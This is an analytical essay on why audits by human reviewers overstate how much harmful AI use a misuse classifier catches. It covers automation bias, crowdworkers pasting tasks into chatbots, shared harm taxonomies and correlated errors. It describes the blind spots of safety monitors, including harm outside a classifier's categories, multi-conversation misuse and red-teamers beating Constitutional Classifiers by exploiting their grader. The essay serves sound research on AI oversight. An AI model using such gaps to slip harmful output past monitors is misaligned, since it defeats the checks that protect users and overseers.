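Radiologists have worked with this kind of assistance for decades, and biopsies and later scans can reveal what they missed. In breast screening, software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a specialist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when the software marks nothing.

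They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty specialists read the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others read them without. The table shows how often the specialists called the cancer patients back.

| What the software had done | With the marks | Without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
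| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software found fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have ended their search early because there were no marks, while others may have noticed something odd but taken the missing mark as reassurance that it was harmless. Readers also miss cancers in both ways without software, overlooking some and noticing but dismissing others, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. A misuse reviewer could similarly skim a conversation with a low score, or read a strange question closely and then trust the score.

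The readers' verdicts also show that using them to grade the software would overstate its recall. The software correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, a true recall of 33%. Readers who never saw its marks found, on average, nine of those 10 and about 11 of the other 20, so its recall measured against the cancers they found would be 44%. Readers who saw the marks found about eight of the 10 and slightly fewer than eight of the other 20, which would raise measured recall to 51%. Showing readers the marks inflated the estimate further, but it was already too high without them because the cancers the software missed were also hard for people to find.

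This comparison has weaknesses. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers themselves. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, although the groups still differed on unmarked cancers when these were excluded (33% against 54%). Half the cases were cancers, far more than in normal practice, and the software missed two thirds of them. The readers who used it knew it from an earlier trial in which it had done much better, and several did not notice the change. Five of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the marks were more useful this time.

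In that earlier trial, fifty readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software, which had no significant effect on the average share of cancers they caught or of healthy women they correctly cleared. But assistance can change which cases people miss without changing how many they miss. In the invented audit, reviewers recognised 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations whether their errors were independent of the classifier's or shared with it, yet the classifier's measured recall was 80% with independent errors and 95% with shared ones. A company that tested only its reviewers' average accuracy with and without assistance would not detect that their errors had become shared.

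Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists had no help in one session. In the other three, the screen displayed "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI. The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong, including four cancers labeled "Normal".

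Radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan on those four cancers 2.7% of the time when they had no AI result, and 33.0% of the time when they saw the wrong result. The rate was 20.7% in a session where the display also drew a box around suspicious areas on the X-rays the AI called abnormal. The four cancers had no box, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these.

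Radiologists also missed somewhat fewer of these cancers (26.7%) when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result on file, although this difference could be chance. If it is real, a misuse reviewer might be less willing to overrule a classifier when the system records every disagreement. The analysis included only five radiologists and four such cancers, so the percentages are rough, but the rise from 2.7% is too large to put down to chance.

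### Paid reviewers who consult a model unasked

Removing suggestions from the screen doesn't guarantee unassisted labels, because a reviewer can paste the conversation into a chatbot in another window. Veselovsky and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 by estimating that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Newer estimates vary greatly by platform and method.

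The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they used it in only 1% of submissions, with no upward trend. The 1% figure omits other chatbots, which most of these people also used.

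Other studies infer language model use from indirect signs. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys in mid-2025 and looked for suspicious copying, pasting and typing patterns. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people in each group and could not confirm their suspicions. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text, which people also do for innocent reasons. Fully automated respondents seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports little sign of them on most platforms and a rate of 16% on Mechanical Turk, probably from older scripted bots.

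The invented audit gives a rough idea of which of these rates would matter. If reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, except that they copy a share of their labels from a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the classifier, measured recall is 80% plus 20 points times that share. Copying 1% of labels raises measured recall from 80% to 80.2%, which no auditor would notice. Copying 10% raises it to 82%, and copying 80% raises it to 96%.

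An average of 1% can hide a serious problem in one category of harm. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If one heavy user labelled all the fraud conversations, for example, the classifier's measured recall for fraud would be 100% whatever its true value.

Detection is also weakest for the kind of answer that misuse reviewers give, such as a choice between "harmful" and "harmless". *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Many of them recognised the writing style, which a choice between two labels doesn't have, and 14 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved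 choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not screen. Clients paid for nearly all assisted work, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

Most of these people were answering research surveys, and a company's trained reviewers may behave differently. A company that hires reviewers through an outside platform has less reason to assume its reviewers will.

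### When better labels are still dependent

Assistance often makes people more accurate, so a company that gives it up may get worse labels. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which introducing detection software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* describes work in which three radiologists detected 69% to 86% of suspicious lung nodules on their own and 89% to 94% with AI. The readers in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* became faster and more accurate with a model's help, although the model alone outperformed them either way. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study also did better with AI when its result was correct.

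These gains may well be worth having if the goal is to decide individual cases. But for measuring a classifier's miss rate, it matters whether the gains fall on conversations the classifier flagged or on ones it missed. The table uses the 1,000 harmful conversations from the invented audit, of which the classifier flags 800 and misses 200. In the assisted rows, the reviewers see the classifier's flags.

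| | Recognised among 800 flagged | Recognised among 200 missed | Reviewers' recall | Classifier's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 640 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Flags help, and reviewers search as carefully as before | 792 | 160 | 95% | 83% |
| Flags help, but reviewers search a little less elsewhere | 792 | 120 | 91% | 87% |
| Flags help, but reviewers search much less elsewhere | 792 | 40 | 83% | 95% |

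In every assisted row, the reviewers are more accurate than they were alone, but the classifier's measured recall is too high. Even reviewers who search as carefully as before overestimate recall, because the flags help them only with conversations the classifier had already caught. Unassisted labels are better for measuring recall, even though they contain more mistakes, because those mistakes fall equally on the conversations the classifier caught and the ones it missed.

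Assisted labels could also give an accurate miss rate if assistance helped reviewers find nearly everything, including what the classifier missed. That is harder if the help comes from the classifier itself, which by definition did not flag the cases it missed. Reviewers can also record their own verdict before seeing the model's. US regulators require this of radiologists who use detection software, and Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had their annotators do the same in *WhoSaidIt*.

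A company could instead take its suggestions from a different model, which might recognise some of what the classifier missed. How much this helps depends on how different the second model's mistakes are. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its average F1 was 0.62, whereas neither model had scored above 0.47 against labels from unassisted people.

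## Reviewers and classifiers that apply the same definition of harm

Reviewers who never see a classifier's verdict can still make the same mistakes if they work from the same rules. Suppose a company's harm taxonomy covers weapons, fraud and hacking but has no category for controlling a partner. A man asks the company's chatbot for messages that will persuade his girlfriend to drop her friends, quit her job and share her location at all times, and the chatbot writes them. The classifier gives the conversation a low score because it wasn't trained to flag such requests. A reviewer reads the messages with some distaste, finds no category that fits and labels the conversation harmless. Both verdicts are correct under the taxonomy, and the audit counts them as agreement.

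### Where the taxonomy enters an audit

A taxonomy can shape an audit at four points. Developers use it to write the classifier's instructions or label its training examples. The company turns it into guidelines for reviewers. Whoever builds the test set collects examples category by category, so a harm without a category gets no examples. If two reviewers disagree about a label, the adjudicator applies the same rules. Because these checks all depend on the same taxonomy, they aren't independent, and the messages to the girlfriend pass all of them for the same reason.

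*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark that relies on one set of rules at almost every stage. MLCommons, an independent organisation, uses it to grade chatbots by how often they give unacceptable answers. Its assessment standard defines 12 categories of hazard, and suppliers wrote 1,000 prompts per category for each of two prompt sets. Three annotators labelled each chatbot answer by the same standard, and the majority vote decided the label. MLCommons then used these labels to train some of the models that grade the chatbots.

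The guidance tells annotators to judge "only on the basis of policy", regardless of their own beliefs. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, they check answers for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. An annotator who notices a dangerously wrong drug dose is therefore supposed to accept the answer if it has a disclaimer.

### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 harmful conversations, and 100 of them involve kinds of harm that the taxonomy omits. The classifier flags 855 of the other 900. Reviewers label exactly those 900 as harmful, so measured recall is 95%. If the classifier flags none of the 100 conversations outside the taxonomy, its true recall is 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5%. It has missed 145 harmful conversations, but the reviewers have identified only 45 of them.

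If g is the share of harm that falls outside the taxonomy, then

true recall = (1 − g) × recall inside the taxonomy + g × recall outside it.

The table keeps recall inside the taxonomy at 95% and recall outside it at zero.

| Share of harm outside the taxonomy | Measured recall | True recall | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 95% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 76% | 24% |

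A classifier may catch some unlisted harm because the harm resembles something on the list. If the classifier caught 20 of the 100 conversations, true recall would be 87.5%, but the reviewers would count those 20 flags as false alarms.

Some developers want a classifier to flag almost none of the harmful content outside its taxonomy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier from Meta that receives a list of harm categories with each conversation. They wanted it to consider only the listed categories, so that users could adapt it to their own policies. For some harmful training examples, they removed from the list every category that the example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". This taught the classifier to pass harmful content that no listed category covers.

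Adding reviewers does not reveal the gap. If five people read every conversation under the same rules, all five will agree that the 100 conversations are harmless. Testing reviewers on examples drawn from the taxonomy does not reveal it either, because they will recognise every one. In the earlier formula, reviewer recall is 0.90 and the conditional covariance is 0.0855, so measured recall is 0.855 + 0.0855/0.90 = 0.95. The reviewers recognise only 45 of the classifier's 145 misses, or 31%, so an upper limit on misses calculated without accounting for the gap is less than a third of what it should be.

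The gap also limits what better training can achieve. If developers raise recall inside the taxonomy from 95% to 99%, the misses they can measure fall by four fifths, from 45 to 9, but the true number of misses falls by only about a quarter, from 145 to 109. If the company instead adds the missing category and updates its reviewers' guidelines, measured recall drops from 95% to 85.5% even though the classifier hasn't changed. Recall figures from different years are therefore hard to compare unless the company says which version of the taxonomy it used for each.

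### How developers build and label their classifiers

According to published accounts, Meta and MLCommons used the same rules for training and testing. Anthropic tested its classifiers by rules that differed from the training rules but covered the same field, and OpenAI has disclosed only part of its method.

Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house red team label 13,997 prompts and responses using a taxonomy with six categories of harm. They trained Llama Guard on a random three quarters of these and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on a set that OpenAI had labelled by its own rules, and on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled using a third definition of harm. The scores below summarise precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

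| Test set (prompts only) | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Each company's tool did best on that company's own test set. The definition of harm affects these results. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on OpenAI's set when it used Meta's categories, and 0.872 when Inan and colleagues gave it OpenAI's categories with descriptions and a few examples of each. But different definitions can't explain the whole pattern, because the test sets also differ in their material and their share of harmful prompts.

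Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are trained mainly on examples written by a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had the model generate requests and answers for each kind of content in a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals.

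To test the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited people to get past them and get answers to ten set questions about such weapons. A second model graded each answer against a list of details taken from an unguarded model's answers to the same question. This grading doesn't rely on the constitution, so a classifier can fail the test even if it has learned the constitution perfectly. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grading model had trouble telling harmless knowledge from usable instructions, and that participants mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading.

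A later version, trained on a chemical-weapons constitution, blocked over 95% of attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. All these attempts sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The result is good evidence that the classifiers can handle unfamiliar ways of disguising a request, but the test didn't measure how they treat dangerous chemistry that both the constitution and the ten questions leave out.

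Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used the same approach to training data and a similar test with eight questions. They added a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the internal activity of the chatbot it protects. They trained the probe on scores from another Constitutional Classifier, so it can learn to miss the same attacks. But the probe's scores matched those of a separate language-model classifier less closely than two such classifiers matched each other, and the combination blocked more attacks than either did alone. Building classifiers in different ways can therefore make their errors more independent even when they learn from the same examples, though it doesn't help with harm that none of those examples include.

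In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. This figure helps estimate how often the system would interrupt legitimate users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as part of its input, so a company can give the same policy to the model and to its reviewers. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advertises "consistency with human moderation" as a benefit. Consistency helps the company treat users alike, but any omission in the policy will affect both the model and the reviewers who check it.

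OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the labels in a trusted "golden set" under every policy. The larger of the model's two versions answered correctly on 46.3% of items, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on 52.2%. OpenAI does not disclose who labelled the golden set or where the model's training labels came from, so outsiders can't tell whether the same people produced both.

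MLCommons keeps its grading models and their training data confidential, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and earn a perfect grade for a system that isn't perfectly safe. This is sensible, but it also stops outsiders from checking what the annotators marked as safe. *AILuminate* includes error bands for the grades, which account for the models' mistakes as measured against human labels but not for harm that the annotators' rules exclude.

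### Training on the reviewers' own labels

Many classifiers never receive a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally collect thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the classifier infers the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common. If the reviewers who label the examples also audit the classifier later, it can learn to miss the same harms they miss, along with learning the rules they apply.

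Suppose reviewers label a training set that contains 1,000 harmful conversations and recognise 800 of them. The other 200 are scam scripts presented as customer-service training. The taxonomy covers fraud, but these reviewers always accept such scripts as real training material and label them safe, so the classifier learns to do the same. On new traffic with the same mix, it flags 95% of the harm that the reviewers recognise and none of the scripts. It therefore catches 760 of every 1,000 harmful conversations, a true recall of 76%. When the same reviewers audit it, they count only 800 conversations as harmful, so they measure recall as 760/800, or 95%.

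Random mistakes would do much less damage. If the 200 mistakes were scattered across all kinds of harm, most examples of each kind would still have the right label, and the classifier could learn to recognise every kind. It might then catch harmful conversations that the reviewers had missed.

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training, as Inan and colleagues did. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. It doesn't expose harms that the shared definition omits, because a random split leaves the same kinds of wrong labels in both the training and test sets.

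Expert labels reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching correct judgments from human experts. If the experts consistently allowed some kind of harmful content and OpenAI treated their verdicts as correct, the model would lose reward for flagging it.

### Agreement that comes from the rules

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) recommends a procedure that makes agreement between people and a model part of writing the policy. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small golden set, then GPT-4 labels the same items without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller classifier.

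This was a quick way to find unclear rules. But the experts examined only the items on which they and GPT-4 disagreed, so a harm that both missed would never have prompted a revision. The procedure also made the golden set unsuitable for measuring missed harms, because the experts had rewritten the policy to improve agreement on those same items. OpenAI said it was experimenting with ways for models to identify risks that existing policies did not cover.

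An experiment shows that detailed rules can increase agreement among human annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each post as hateful or not.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
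| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Röttger and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the guidelines almost certainly caused the difference. A company that sees a kappa of 0.78 among its own reviewers can conclude that they understand its rules, but not that the rules are complete, because guidelines that left out a whole category of abuse could produce equally high agreement.

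In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), the researcher Mitchell Gordon suggests that more precise definitions also lead annotators to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. When Gordon and colleagues adjusted the test labels for toxic speech to reflect how much people truly disagree, the score of conventional AI models fell from 0.95 to at most 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

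### Harms that people see and the labels omit

Some annotators use comments to describe problems that the form's options don't cover. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. People from the testing project that supplied the images had written the prompts to provoke unsafe results. Annotators rated how harmful each image was, chose reasons such as bias, violence or sexual content, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on about 17% of the ratings.

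Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times in total. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent content, but the next largest group concerned images that the annotators had not marked as harmful. Others wrote that distorted faces disturbed them, although the task had not asked about image quality. Many also judged the prompt separately from the image, writing remarks such as "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

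The comments about prompts matter most for misuse. Annotators were told to prioritize the image, so a harmful request that produced a harmless picture could go unrecorded. The emotional reactions are weaker evidence, since a frightening picture doesn't necessarily help anyone cause harm. A third of the annotators left no comments, so the counts can't show how common these concerns were.

In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) collected 400 prompts written by people who are blind or have low vision and 400 by people with dwarfism, describing how they would like to appear in everyday scenes. Three image generators each produced one picture per prompt, 2,400 in all. General-purpose safety detectors classified every picture as safe.

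Five disability experts then judged the pictures by guidelines developed for each community. They looked for six kinds of harm per community, such as blindfolds or mechanical eyes on blind people, and adults with dwarfism shown as children or fantasy characters. On a sample of 100 pictures, agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.65 for the blind and low-vision community and 0.97 for people with dwarfism. A single expert then labelled each picture. The experts found violations in 32.2% of the pictures for the blind and low-vision community and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism.

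The detectors had zero recall on content the communities defined as harmful, although such detectors reach an F1 of about 0.9 on the general harms they were built for. The models still scored below random guessing even with the new guidelines in their instructions. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other when given worked examples or more specific questions. A company that discovers a gap in its taxonomy may therefore need new training examples as well as a new rule.

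These percentages show that a detector can perform well under its own guidelines and still miss all the harm defined by another set. They don't estimate the gap in a misuse taxonomy, because the prompts were innocent and the harm lay in demeaning portrayals.

Developers can also look for omissions by studying past incidents. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and assembled 68 conversations in which an AI system had misbehaved. They derived ten categories of hazard from the incidents instead of from a policy, then tested ten moderation systems on the conversations and found a significant gap in protection. But intentional abuse caused only 15% of the incidents, and misinformation was the most common hazard, so a misuse classifier could miss many of these conversations because it wasn't designed to catch them.

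### Policy violations and harm

A company might reply that a classifier's job is to enforce the company's rules, so failing to flag a conversation that those rules allow is not a miss.

Röttger and colleagues give good reasons for this view. They distinguish descriptive labelling, which records what annotators believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them all to apply one belief set out in guidelines. They argue that a social media company needs prescriptive labels because its models have to apply its content policy consistently. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the chosen definition. The low agreement in the experiment suggests that if reviewers relied on personal judgment instead, the verdict on a user's conversation would depend heavily on who read it.

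The reply is sound if the company wants to know the rate of missed policy violations, which is the share of policy-violating conversations that the classifier passes. It doesn't work for the rate of missed harm, which is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier passes. A woman whose partner uses the chatbot to isolate her is harmed even though the taxonomy has no category for it. The table shows both rates for the example in which 10% of harm falls outside the taxonomy.

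| Rate | In the example | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Missed policy violations | 45 of 900 (5%) | The classifier enforces the written policy, or a new version enforces it better than the old one |
| Missed harm | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) | Little harmful use gets past the classifier |

MLCommons states that its taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A company with similar labels can report that its classifier catches 95% of policy violations, but those labels don't support the claim that the classifier catches 95% of misuse.

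Prescriptive labelling also depends on guidelines, which can be wrong by their writers' own standards. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only come close to covering every case, and treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If the writers forgot a category, annotators may not disagree, because each can correctly conclude that no rule applies.

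A policy can also be too broad. Suppose the company's rules also ban 300 harmless conversations, such as ones where novelists write poisoning scenes, and the classifier catches all of them. It now catches 1,155 of 1,200 policy violations, or 96%, but still misses the same 145 harmful conversations. Catching easy, harmless violations can raise the share of violations caught without making anyone safer.

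The rate of missed harm is harder to measure, because someone has to judge conversations by a standard other than the company's policy, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Xu and colleagues note that content harmful to one community may be irrelevant to another. People disagree less about nerve gas, where the main difficulty is the technical one of deciding which information would help someone make it. A company that publishes a rate of missed harm for contested harms, such as hateful or demeaning content, also needs to say whose definition of harm it used.

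## Harmful material that is hard for both to recognise

Some harmful conversations are harder to recognise than others, so human reviewers and the classifier would miss some of the same ones in an audit, even if the taxonomy were complete and the reviewers never saw the classifier's verdict. Reviewers and classifiers rarely miss a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, but both may miss a question about growing a virus if it is worded as trouble with a cell culture.

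### Easy and hard conversations

Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations are easy to recognise and 200 are hard. The classifier and the reviewers each catch 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group.

| | Easy (800) | Hard (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Reviewers recognise | 760 | 40 | 800 |
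| Both catch | 722 | 8 | 730 |
| Neither catches (shared misses) | 2 | 128 | 130 |

As in the invented audit, the classifier and the reviewers each have a recall of 80%. The classifier's recall measured against the reviewers' labels is 730/800, or 91%. Both miss the same 130 conversations, and all but two of these are hard. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 conversations, they would share 40 misses.

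The joint detection rate is 0.73 and the product of the two separate rates is 0.64, so the conditional covariance is 0.09. With two groups, there is a shorter way to get the same number:

conditional covariance = share easy × share hard × classifier's gap × reviewers' gap.

Each gap is recall on easy conversations minus recall on hard ones, here 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.09.

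The covariance is zero if either gap is zero. Reviewers who recognised 60% of the easy conversations and 60% of the hard ones would be worse overall, but they would correctly measure the classifier's recall as 80%.

### Why separate work produces the same failures

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some had separate teams write programs from the same specification, ran the programs side by side and used the majority answer. They hoped that teams that didn't communicate would make different mistakes.

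Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too optimistic. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If two programs come from this population independently, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

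chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the chance of a joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, the difficulty is the chance of a miss, which is 5% for easy conversations and 80% for hard ones. Its average is 0.20 and its variance is 0.09, the same as the covariance.

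The effect can be very large when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other is likely to fail too.

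The model also covers majority votes, which many companies use to settle labels. If most programs fail on an input, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose three reviewers like those in the example read every conversation and the majority decides. Their recall on easy conversations rises from 95% to 99%, but on hard ones it falls from 20% to 10%. Overall, the panel recognises 81.5% of the harm, compared with 80% for one reviewer. The classifier's measured recall rises from 91% to 93%, which is further from its true recall of 80%.

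Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that both programs come from one population suits two similarly trained reviewers better than it suits a reviewer and a classifier. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance is small if inputs that are hard for one method are only slightly harder than average for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

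### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in software, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They noted that two earlier experiments had treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed. Those experiments could therefore overlook errors common to both programs, just as an audit overlooks harmful material that both the human reviewer and the classifier miss.

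Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

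Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates predicted only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and when asked which parts of the task were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

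The experiment used short programs for a single problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, human reviewers can catch a lot of what a classifier misses, but far less than they would if their errors were independent of the classifier's.

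### What is hard for both a classifier and a reviewer

Specialist subjects probably cause some of the misses that reviewers and classifiers share, as in the cell-culture example. Unfamiliar languages can cause them too. If a language is rare in the training data, the classifier will probably be less accurate in it, and the company may also have no reviewer who reads it well. A reviewer who relies on machine translation may miss a threat that depends on tone or idiom.

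Some harmful material is hard to recognise because harmless material uses nearly the same words. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) discusses posts that contain a racial slight and posts in which someone recalls suffering one. According to earlier research it cites, moderation systems and human moderators both struggle to tell these apart, so they often remove the recollections and leave the slights online. If the systems and the moderators err on the same posts, they share both misses and false alarms.

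Other harm is visible only across several conversations. A man who asks for advice about the same woman every few days may be stalking her, even though each conversation alone reads like ordinary dating advice. A classifier that processes one conversation at a time can't detect this, and neither can a reviewer who sees only that conversation, however skilled they are.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful conversations look harmless without the user's earlier conversations. The classifier and the reviewers see only one conversation at a time, so both miss all 100. Each independently catches 90% of the other 900. The classifier's true recall is 81%, but its recall measured against the reviewers' labels is 90%, and it would stay at 90% if more reviewers read the conversations without the history. If the company shows reviewers each user's history and they recognise 80 of the 100, they recognise 890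 harmful conversations. The classifier flagged 729 of these, so measured recall falls to 82%, close to the true figure.

Engineers try to give each part of a safety system different information so that the parts don't share the same restricted view. For instance, an aircraft may have instruments that estimate its speed from different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the parts will fail independently, because their designers may still find the same situations difficult. Similarly, a reviewer who has the full history can still misread a technical question that the classifier also misjudged.

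#### Evidence that people and models struggle with the same items

In Alberdi and colleagues' breast-screening study, specialists who never saw the software's marks still tended to miss the same cancers as the software. Their results correspond to a conditional covariance of about 0.07, though the figure may differ in ordinary screening.

*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared the effort people and models spent on the same content moderation decisions, measured by the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning before they answered. In the experiment, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a content policy. Three leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, judged the same pairs.

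People took longer on pairs of posts that led the models to reason for longer. When both contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people needed an extra 4.5 seconds, about 40% of the median time. All three models also produced much more reasoning on these pairs. Davidson concludes that "the same cases challenge both humans and AI."

The experiment measured effort, so it is evidence of shared difficulty but not of shared errors. Extra effort may prevent mistakes. Effort also reveals only the difficulty that a person or model notices, and both may quickly pass a well-disguised harmful request. Davidson suggests that long reasoning could indicate which cases need human review, but this would not help with harmful requests that seem easy to judge.

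### Rare targets

Harm is rare in real traffic, and people often overlook things they seldom encounter, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

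*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in professionals too, specifically radiologists and airport security staff. In a hospital study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to normal breast-screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that roughly half of missed cancers may be missed because cancer is rare.

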